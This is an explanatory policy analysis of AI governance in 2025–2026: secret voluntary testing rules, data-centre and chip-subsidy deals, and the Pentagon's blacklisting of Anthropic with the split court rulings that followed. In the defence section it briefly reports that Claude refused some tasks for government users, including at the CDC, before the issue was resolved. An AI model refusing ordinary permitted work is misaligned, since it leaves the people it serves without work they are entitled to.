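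Many of these critics are not against government review. Transformer argues that dangerous models probably need it, but calls the June version the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A licensing law would normally give an applicant criteria, a decision deadline and a way to challenge a refusal.

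### The administration's position and the case for flexible review

The administration says participation is voluntary. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) highlights the clause on licensing and contrasts working "hand-in-hand" with industry with Biden's "top-down" regulation. It also says the administration does not pick winners and losers, which is hard to reconcile with officials later choosing which companies could use a new model first. The fact sheet came out ten days before the order against Anthropic, so it doesn't address that case. After the partial lifting, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that the department had worked for two weeks to protect both security and America's lead in AI.

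Some security experts see good reasons for a flexible system. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren sees the order as a way to give defenders a head start. Banks, utilities and software companies would get a powerful model first and use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can use a similar one. He doubts the head start will last long, because many organisations are slow to install fixes and rival models soon catch up. He expects American developers to take part anyway, if only to avoid stricter rules.

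Vinh Nguyen argues that a model's abilities change with every update and with the software around it, and that the government can see them only if developers give it access. He thinks success depends less on the legal text than on whether both sides treat the access as real collaboration.

The summer's events partly support the case for flexibility. Lutnick acted three days after Anthropic released its models and changed the terms twice in the following 18 days, which an agency could not have done through ordinary rulemaking. But the events also undermine another argument for voluntary testing. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a licensing system would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. A month later, with no licensing law in place, the administration used its export powers to block a model. Anthropic was already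 in a dispute with the Pentagon, so outsiders had reason to wonder about the motive, although the administration's allies denied a connection.

The second Just Security article, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, accepts the order's benchmark but would make the review mandatory. A hacking test has a fairly objective result, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. A voluntary system can't reach a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. Nguyen's account suggests that measurement is harder, since a model that seems unremarkable in isolated tests may become dangerous when someone connects it to other tools. That is a good reason to revise the threshold often, but not to keep the procedure secret, because officials can publish each new version.

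### What the missing text prevents

A developer that missed the August briefing doesn't know whether the government would consider its model "state of the art", what protection its trade secrets would get, or how to ask for a review. Semafor reported industry concerns that such companies might stay out of the system because they know too little about it. Companies that attended can plan their launches around the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be deciding who gets a head start in the industry.

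Customers have a different problem, which Legion's founder described in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a statement supporting the Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit for the framework's text. He learned of the June order when Fable 5 stopped working while he and two engineers were using it to develop software. Legion had not yet sold a product that depended on the model, so it lost development time but no customers. Rothrock now has to decide whether to move some of his few engineers to building a backup in case it happens again. He argues that a business can plan around strict rules if it can see them, but that Legion can't estimate the risk without knowing what triggers a suspension.

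A customer also can't effectively contest its exclusion from a list of trusted partners, because it would need to show that officials had ignored or misapplied criteria it doesn't know. Rothrock doesn't know whether Legion's competitors were on the June list or how Legion could have applied. He at least had an official order to challenge in court, while the companies that had to wait for GPT-5.6 had none, because OpenAI had limited the release itself at the government's request. A voluntary arrangement can therefore have much of the effect of an order while leaving outsiders little to sue over.

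The Center for American Progress illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party's national committee early access before an election but not the other's. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if it did, the public and the excluded party might not find out.

Congress can change the system but can't compare the government's conduct with the framework's unpublished terms. With the text, members could check whether the September request to keep models from Britain followed the rules, such as any limit on the length of reviews or any provision for delaying a model's release to an ally. For now, they can only ask the administration. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick on 18 June that questioned his new use of export controls. The U.S. Senate letter of 3 August, from five senators, gave the administration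 30 days to answer nine questions, including whether a company gets notice, can submit technical evidence and can appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated way round a safeguard from an unacceptable risk.

The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They wrote that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic, though other news could have moved the price. Members of Congress are drafting bills for mandatory review, but they may not have read the rules of the system they are trying to improve.

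### Appeals for publication

The secrecy drew objections from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and wrote that the country could not rely on "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reported. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has proposed federal regulation of frontier AI, said she was disappointed. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued on 10 August that hiding the testing system was contrary to the rule of law.

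On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which advocates AI regulation, published the letter. Its signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation. The 28 organisations accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some passages, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Their main reasons were that secret rules would erode public trust, favour the largest companies over small and open-source developers, and leave Congress without information it needs to write a law.

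The request would allow the benchmark to stay classified. The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably doesn't contain the tests, and officials could redact any threshold it includes.

No AI developer signed the letter. Those that attended the August briefing already know the terms, and publishing them would help their competitors. A smaller developer would gain more from publication, but it may not want to complain in public if it hopes to be invited to the next briefing.

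## Compute and manufacturing deals

Governments have more to bargain with when a company wants to build a data centre or a chip factory than when they ask to test its model. They can withhold land, permits, electricity or money until the company meets its commitments, and reclaim money if it stops meeting them. In several prominent deals, governments have not used this leverage. The US Commerce Department used it in its subsidy contract with Intel, but the two sides removed most of the conditions nine months after signing.

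### Conditions and the evidence for them

The simplest condition is to pay in stages, as the company reaches milestones such as a finished building or the first chips off a production line. A clawback lets the government recover money it has already paid, but the government has to prove a breach first.

Under profit sharing, the company owes the government a percentage of a project's earnings above an agreed level. Under an equity deal, the government receives shares. Neither makes the company build anything, but the public gets something back if the investment does well. A government can also ask for capacity instead of money, such as a fixed share of a data centre's computing time for hospitals and universities. Public landlords, planning authorities and grid operators can attach conditions to leases, permits and electricity connections.

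| Condition | Evidence that the company met it | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staged payment | Invoices, and proof that the company paid them | The company and the funding agency |
| Milestone | Inspections, production records, customer contracts | The company and the agency, though anyone can see a finished building |
| Clawback | Proof of a breach, then a record of repayment | The agency |
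| Profit sharing | Accounts for the project and a calculation of the share | The company, its accountant and the agency |
| Equity | Share register and securities filings | Anyone, if the company is listed |
| Reserved public capacity | Logs of the computing time or chips supplied | The company and the public bodies that use them |
| Land, power and permits | Lease, planning file, connection agreement, meter readings | The landowner, the council and the grid operator |

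An outsider can photograph a half-built factory or read a listed company's accounts. Reserved computing capacity is harder to check, because an outsider can't see whether the health service is using a tenth of a data centre's chips. Checking that term depends on the usage records the operator agrees to hand over.

### Stargate UK

The only firm wording in the infrastructure clause of Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is that the company "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the infrastructure that ministers wanted, which a few meetings would satisfy. The rest of the clause lists things the two sides may explore, with no site, date, sum of money or number of megawatts. OpenAI (2025) accurately described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

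Two months later, during Trump's state visit, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a data-centre project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* presented it as following from the memorandum, but the partners were OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds data centres. The government had no contract to enforce. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, Nscale had announced that OpenAI would "explore offtake of up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs" in early 2026. Offtake means agreeing in advance to use a supplier's output, so OpenAI would consider renting these AI chips. The number could later grow to 31,000. The only site Nscale named was Cobalt Park in north-east England.

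OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. OpenAI had not gone through with the chip rental, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. Computer Weekly found no planning applications or construction of data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park. None of this broke a promise, because OpenAI had only promised to explore the project.

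Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure why it stopped. Its complaint about regulation was partly about copyright, because the government had dropped a plan to let AI developers train on protected works unless the owners objected. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called that reason "laughable" because the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy government chief information officer, thought OpenAI was reducing its risks before a stock market listing and perhaps putting pressure on ministers. Bloomberg also linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to control spending before the listing. A contract with a milestone would at least have required OpenAI to explain the delay.

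An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*) that, under the memorandum, the company was still "delivering on the commitments" to bring AI into public services, although DSIT had recently confirmed that it had run no trials under it. In July, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) relayed the newspaper's report that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. The article also links Stargate UK to an earlier finding that the planned supercomputer site was a scaffolding yard, but that yard seems to have been at Loughton in Essex, where Nscale had a separate project with Microsoft.

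The Loughton project did rest on a binding contract. Microsoft had agreed to be the main customer of a £2 billion data centre with about 23,000 Nvidia chips, and announced it during the same state visit as part of a $30 billion investment in Britain. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* reported in autumn 2026 that Microsoft had ended the contract without giving a public reason. The local electricity network operator had reportedly told Nscale that the site would not get enough power until the early to mid-2030s, years after its planned opening in 2027. Any compensation would go to Nscale, since the government was not a party to that contract either.

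The public probably lost little money on the two projects. The UK government offers relief on energy costs in AI Growth Zones, but Verdict reports that it starts in 2027, and developers can't claim it for a data centre they never build. The larger risk is that a stalled project keeps a place in the queue for electricity that another developer could have used.

### Britain's bargain over grid power

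The new Burnham government addressed the queue for grid connections on 28 October 2026 in a policy called the Data Centre Covenant. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains that developers are expected to meet tests on energy costs, local benefits, the environment, jobs and security. Ministers will then help projects they judge "strategic" get to the front of the queue, though they have not yet defined "strategic". About 315 data-centre schemes are waiting, with a combined demand of 73 gigawatts, compared with Britain's peak demand of about 45 gigawatts in 2025. Ministers can therefore offer developers a place near the front, which is worth a lot of money, without spending public funds.

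Some of the tests are easy to audit. Under the Covenant, new centres should achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning they draw no more than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. An auditor can check this with meters. Strategic projects should report their energy and water use every year and agree a plan for local investment. Under the security test, data centres should provide secure computing for the National Health Service and other public services, which is a form of reserved capacity. An auditor could check this only after someone had specified the number of chips or hours.

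The Covenant is policy, not law, so ministers have most of their leverage before a data centre gets its power connection, while it still needs their help. A draft national planning statement would make several of the tests criteria for approving large projects in England, and planning authorities can enforce the conditions they attach to a permission. Giving one project priority also disadvantages others. The Covenant raises the possibility of transferring connection contracts that other developers already hold, but does not explain whether those developers would have to consent or would be compensated.

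The energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a stronger measure. Projects above 40 megawatts that use or affect the national transmission network would put up a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer, and would lose it if they gave up or broke the rules. For a 50-megawatt centre like Loughton, the deposit would be between £11.9 million and £35.6 million. It works like the fixed sum in a contract, except that the regulator holds the money from the start. But the developer would bear the cost, so Microsoft could still have walked away and left Nscale with the loss. Ofgem would also need to decide how to treat projects fairly when they fail because of grid delays.

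Ofgem also proposes asking projects in the queue for proof of progress, including evidence of a credible customer. The phrase "explore offtake" would be weak evidence of such a customer.

### The Energy Department's agreements

In December 2025 the US Energy Department announced memoranda with 24 organisations for its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. The organisations had either answered a request for information or already had projects with the department and its laboratories. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum "to explore opportunities" for working together on AI and advanced computing, wording close to that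 of the British memorandum.

It is not clear whether any of the memoranda are public, and one published copy would not be enough to judge the rest because the terms may differ between companies. The chief executive of Radical AI, a New York company with no existing project at the department, told FedScoop that the company "went back and forth" with officials to adapt its memorandum to its expertise. Larger companies could presumably do the same.

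The department has more leverage as a landowner. In July 2025 it chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, for data centres that private companies would build. Companies need a lease or similar contract to use federal land, and the government can end it if they break the terms. An order President Biden signed in January 2025 would have used this power to make developers pay for construction and bring in enough new clean electricity for their sites, but President Trump revoked it that July. The government can still write such conditions into individual leases, but its negotiators now decide case by case whether to ask for them.

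### Intel's original award

Intel makes chips and does not build frontier AI models, but its CHIPS Act award shows in detail how binding terms work, because stock market rules led it to publish the contract. The U.S. Department of Commerce awarded the company up to $7.865 billion in November 2024. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) allocates $3.94 billion for Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio, $500 million for New Mexico and the remaining $65 million for training workers.

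The department reimbursed Intel only for costs it had already paid, and only after Intel reached a milestone. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), the report that US listed companies file after a major event, describes milestones for spending, completing buildings, developing a manufacturing process, producing wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) and winning outside customers. Intel then sent the department its invoices, proof that it had reached the milestone and a certificate signed by one of its officers. Officials could ask for more documents and consult their own experts. Once satisfied, they had 30 days to pay.

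This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the company. If Intel couldn't show that a production line was working, it didn't get the money, and there was no need to argue about damages. The customer milestones were especially demanding because Intel could build everything on time and still fail to attract outside customers.

If Intel missed the final deadline for a factory, the department could also demand repayment on a rising scale, taking into account the reasons for the delay, including chip market conditions. It could recover no more than 20 per cent if it expected Intel to finish within a year of the deadline. For the most serious breaches, it could demand full repayment. It could also reject Intel's future applications or start proceedings to bar the company from government business.

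Money would be a poor remedy for breaches of some duties. Intel therefore agreed in advance that the department could ask a court to order it to file its reports or open its books. Intel also agreed not to argue that damages would be enough, and the department did not have to prove any loss. A testing agreement could use the same clause for access to models, because money would also be a poor remedy when a developer gives testers a model twenty days late.

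Profit sharing applied in Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico. If a project's total cash flow passed a threshold, Intel would pay the Commerce Department a percentage of the excess, up to 75 per cent of the award for that project. Intel's accountant had to certify the calculation each year. The department could have checked whether Intel paid the right amount, but Intel blacked out the percentages in the public copy, so the public could have checked only that the payment stayed under the cap.

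### From conditions to shares

By August 2025 Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its award. On 22 August it agreed to give the government shares in return for the rest of the award and for money from Secure Enclave, a separate programme under which Intel makes advanced chips for the US government. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) puts the combined amount at $8.87 billion. The department would receive 274.6 million shares for the remaining $5.695 billion of the original award, at $20.74 each. Another 158.7 million shares went into escrow with a third party, to be released as Secure Enclave payments arrive. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) put the whole stake at 9.9 per cent of the company.

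Five days later the two sides amended the original contract, and Intel received the $5.695 billion in full. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists the terms the amendment removed and those it kept.

| Term | November 2024 | After 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, after each milestone | All the remaining money at once |
| Project milestones | Required for payment | Removed |
| Profit sharing | Up to 75 per cent of a project's award | Removed |
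| Workforce policies | Set by the contract | Only what the law requires |
| Dividends and share buybacks | Restricted | Intel may not use award money for them |
| Expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries | Restricted | Restricted |
| Joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Restricted | Restricted |
| Government shareholding | None | 274.6 million shares, plus those in escrow |

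Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion, the full amount of the award, on eligible costs. This makes the early payment easier to defend, since the public wasn't paying for work Intel hadn't started. But the original contract tied payment to results as well as spending. It reserved $1.5 billion for a factory in Ohio, and Intel's list of surviving conditions doesn't require the company to finish that factory. The list also omits a promise to spend at least $35 billion on research and development in the United States from 2024 to 2028.

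Intel (2025) announced that the change would end the clawback and profit sharing on the $2.2 billion it already had, "to create permanency of capital". Intel warned in a later filing that the department might still demand repayment if the company breaks one of the remaining conditions. Both statements can be true if the clawback for unfinished factories has ended and the one for prohibited foreign expansion remains. The filing describes the remaining limits on foreign expansion, research and use of the money as requirements of the CHIPS Act. The department had negotiated the milestones, so it could agree to drop them, but it could not waive requirements that Congress had enacted. A government that wants a condition to outlast a change of administration therefore has a reason to put it in a statute.

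The shares have an advantage over the old profit-sharing terms, which were capped, because their value can rise without limit. The government also bought them below the market price and can sell them from August 2026, although only through widely distributed offerings. But it got no board seat or special right to information, and it must follow the board's recommendations in most votes. It gains if Intel prospers in any way, including by building less in Ohio.

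One new term is meant to influence what Intel does. The government holds warrants that let it buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent within five years. If Intel sold control while its shares were trading well above $20, the government could buy cheaply at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants are binding, and outsiders can audit them because a listed company could hardly sell such a large stake in secret. The escrow account may also let the public follow Secure Enclave, a programme whose output is mostly hidden, because the release of shares depends on payments under it.

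Intel warned its shareholders that the deal might not hold. A court or another branch of government could find it unauthorised, Commerce can change the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws, and no other agency has promised to support it. Intel added that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain". An AI developer that relied on an agency's promise would face the same difficulties.

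Contracts this detailed between a government and an AI developer for making chips or servers are hard to find. The Genesis memoranda concern the use of AI in research, and Stargate UK was a plan to rent chips from someone else. If an AI developer does ask for public money to build a factory, Intel's November 2024 terms would be a better model than the later ones, because they tied the money to the factory.

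### How outsiders learn the terms

Most of what the public knows about the Intel deal comes from disclosures required by securities law. A listed American company must report a material contract within a few days if it creates enforceable rights or duties, so a binding deal can trigger disclosure that a memorandum of understanding does not. Anthropic became subject to these rules when it listed its shares in November 2026. But a contract is material only if it is important to the company's finances, and a $200 million deal may not meet that test for a company of Anthropic's size.

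A company preparing to sell shares has to be similarly open. Nscale identified Microsoft and Anthropic as expected major customers in its prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*. This gave the information to both investors and people interested in British AI policy.

Subsidy registers cover unlisted companies. British public bodies must publish most subsidies above £100,000 in a national database, and the US government lists its awards on a public website. Both show who received how much, but seldom on what conditions. Help that involves no payment can be missing from both. A faster grid connection, for example, could be worth more than a grant and leave less of a record. In *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025), a government source says ministers did not put a deal with Google Cloud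 out to tender "as no money was changing hands".

Planning files often contain more than the parties meant to reveal. Documents in the Loughton case show that the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council's chief executive urging approval, and that planning officers cited his letter when they signed off the project. The absence of files can also be informative, as with the missing applications at Cobalt Park. But planning files tend to appear late. *Council backed Devon AI datacentre before it went public* (Stan, 2026) describes documents showing that an English council supported a £13.8 billion project by the energy company Xlinks a year before residents heard of it.

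In the United States, companies often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing a site, and refer to the project by a code name. Officials who sign may be unable to tell residents which company is coming or how much water it will need. OpenAI's proposed $20 billion data centre in Effingham County, Georgia, is known as Project Camellia. Three residents have sued over it, alleging that planning decisions went ahead without adequate public scrutiny, according to IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (2026). No court has yet accepted their account. Georgia law lets a judge set aside a decision that officials made in an unlawfully closed meeting, so residents there, unlike outsiders to a testing agreement, have a right to sue over the secrecy itself.

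### What confidentiality should cover

Companies have good reasons to keep some terms secret. If a chipmaker reveals what one customer pays for a wafer, the others will ask for the same price. A landowner who learns that OpenAI wants his field will charge more for it. Rivals can use delivery dates for scarce chips to work out how much computing power a developer will have and when. Detailed plans of a data centre could help someone attack it.

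These reasons justify less secrecy than companies usually ask for, and some of them expire. The reason for hiding a buyer's name ends once the buyer has the land, which can happen well before a council votes on the project. Intel's redacted percentages are harder to judge. Disclosing them might have let customers estimate the profits Intel expected from each site, and may still do so, although Intel will never make the payments. Yet Intel published the size of each award, the cap on profit sharing, the scale for repayments and the full list of remedies. It was still willing to sign, and nobody has shown that rivals gained from reading these terms.

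A government can publish the amount of public support, the completion date and the penalty for missing it without disclosing the price of a chip. A grid connection date is more sensitive, because competitors can learn from it when a data centre will open. But the public learned from press reports of the warning that Loughton might wait until the 2030s for power, after ministers had promoted the project for a year. A council can't weigh the promised jobs and investment without knowing whether the building will have electricity. An American agency that holds such information may still withhold it under the FOIA exemption for commercial information, even if the company's reason for secrecy has gone.

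## Defence contracts with AI companies

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, buys AI models under agreements that bind both sides. Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from lawsuits. The Intercept sued to obtain the documents, and Anthropic sued after the department blacklisted it in a dispute over how the military could use its models.

### The July 2025 agreements

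The department announced an award to OpenAI in June 2025 and matching awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which it would reach only if the department took up all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, the companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

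Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement". Congress created these agreements to free the department from most of the rules on federal purchasing. The two sides negotiate points that standard clauses from the government's published rulebook would cover in an ordinary purchase, including the government's right to end the deal for its convenience. The department uses these agreements to attract technology companies that would refuse the standard clauses or the accounting rules that come with them. If a prototype succeeds and the company won its award in a competition, the department can move to a production contract without holding another competition.

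An other transaction agreement still creates legal duties, and it gives a supplier more room to ask for unusual terms, such as limits on use. But its terms may appear only in the document itself, whereas anyone can look up the standard clauses of an ordinary federal contract. The 2025 announcements gave little beyond the maximum value and a general purpose. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic on the government's public spending website, an $18,960 award from the State Department.

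### The two uses Anthropic excluded

The department used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through other companies' platforms, and those companies had accepted a usage policy that contained Anthropic's limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the version in force in January 2026 allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control.

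The limits on military use of Claude were contractually binding, but not even Anthropic could audit compliance with them. The company couldn't see what military users typed into Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. If an intelligence unit had used the model to profile Americans in bulk, Anthropic could have learned of it only through a leak or from its customers.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's own platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could do serious harm. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect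 Americans enough.

The department objected that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, later complained that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the court found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

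### From ultimatum to blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

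On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

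The legal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, and on 3 March Hegseth signed designations under two separate statutes. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

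The contract was worth at most $200 million to Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. A supplier deciding whether to insist on a clause would therefore have to consider much more than the contract's value. Harris and Cho suggest that the damage may have been small, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. But a judge suspended most of the restrictions on 26 March, so later growth is poor evidence of how much damage they would have done.

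### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California issued the March injunction. On 8 April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' reasoning that the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company mattered less than the department's freedom to obtain AI during an active military conflict.

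Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and the appeals court ruled two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the appeals ruling in detail.

| Question | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, a 2010 law on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
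| What conduct counts? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No, because the law concerns covert acts and not open bargaining | Yes, because it trained restrictions into Claude |
| Were milder measures available? | Hegseth said not, but the record contains no analysis | He could reasonably choose a clean break |
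| Why did the department act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, since officials showed no urgency | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough |
| What happened to the designation? | Lin cancelled it and barred enforcement | It remains in force |

The different wording of the statutes explains much of the split. The appeals court accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive under the older law. But it based its own finding on what the supplier does to the product, and held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 Act without a hostile motive.

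The courts disagreed about the government's motive, though both cited its continued negotiations with Anthropic. Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. She also noted that the department had given the company a top-secret clearance while the company's restrictions were in place, and was still negotiating with it after the designation. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without retaliation, and that officials kept seeking a deal after it published its views. Lin's explanation accounts better for the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts and for the ban on unrelated business, which the department's own lawyers conceded Hegseth had no authority to impose.

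The government won in Washington after dropping its most alarming claim, Michael's suggestion that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't reach a model once the department had installed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, including some at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That agency had been using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one built for national-security work, and Anthropic had since resolved the problem with the agency.

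Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", like the verbs around it, should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that under the majority's reading a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". According to National Law Review, that reading might extend to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill, because the company could also "deny" the government a service.

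There was also a dispute over how quickly the department had explained itself. The majority found that the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons, but Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives 19 March as the date the company received the 3 March determination, by which time it had already sued.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case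 Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The prediction is plausible because the legal question matters well beyond Anthropic, but full-court rehearings are rare.

For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban as an active requirement despite the California ruling. The ban covers only products that a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract", and it isn't clear whether that includes an accounting tool built on Claude, for example. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, which would bring back part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

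### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the order against Anthropic. By 1 May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Since Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, these companies probably accepted the clause. But that order was an instruction to officials, and it doesn't prove what any particular company signed or what else it obtained in return.

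OpenAI published parts of its agreement, which allow the department to use the model for all lawful purposes but not to let it direct autonomous weapons on its own where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the company announced additional wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. These terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's exclusions, but the limit on weapons largely follows existing law and policy, so it might allow more if the department relaxed its policy. Anthropic's exclusion would have stayed the same until both sides agreed to change it.

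Amodei told his staff that the protections OpenAI had described were "safety theater", according to an internal memo leaked to The Information. He runs a competitor and was writing on the day of the blacklisting, so his claim needs independent support. Outsiders could test it only with the full contract, because a definition or exception elsewhere can change what a published sentence means. The government blacked out passages of OpenAI's contract that might contain such terms, and Google's classified contract remains secret.

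Anthropic's lawsuit, by contrast, made the company's negotiations public, because the government filed its entire administrative record on the court's open docket, including months of emails between Amodei and Michael. The public therefore knows more about the terms Anthropic refused than about most of those its competitors accepted.

### Who can use a binding clause

The two exclusions would mainly have protected people outside the contract, such as Americans whose data the military might collect and civilians within range of an autonomous weapon. These people could not have sued over a breach, just as the Californian county that complained of drug prices could not, and they would have struggled to prove one without seeing the contract. Only Anthropic had a reason to invoke the exclusions for them, but it couldn't see how the military was using its model.

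Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. In California, Anthropic won back the right to compete for government work, but it did not win the clause it had fought for. Neither court had to decide whether a judge would have enforced the exclusions against the military.

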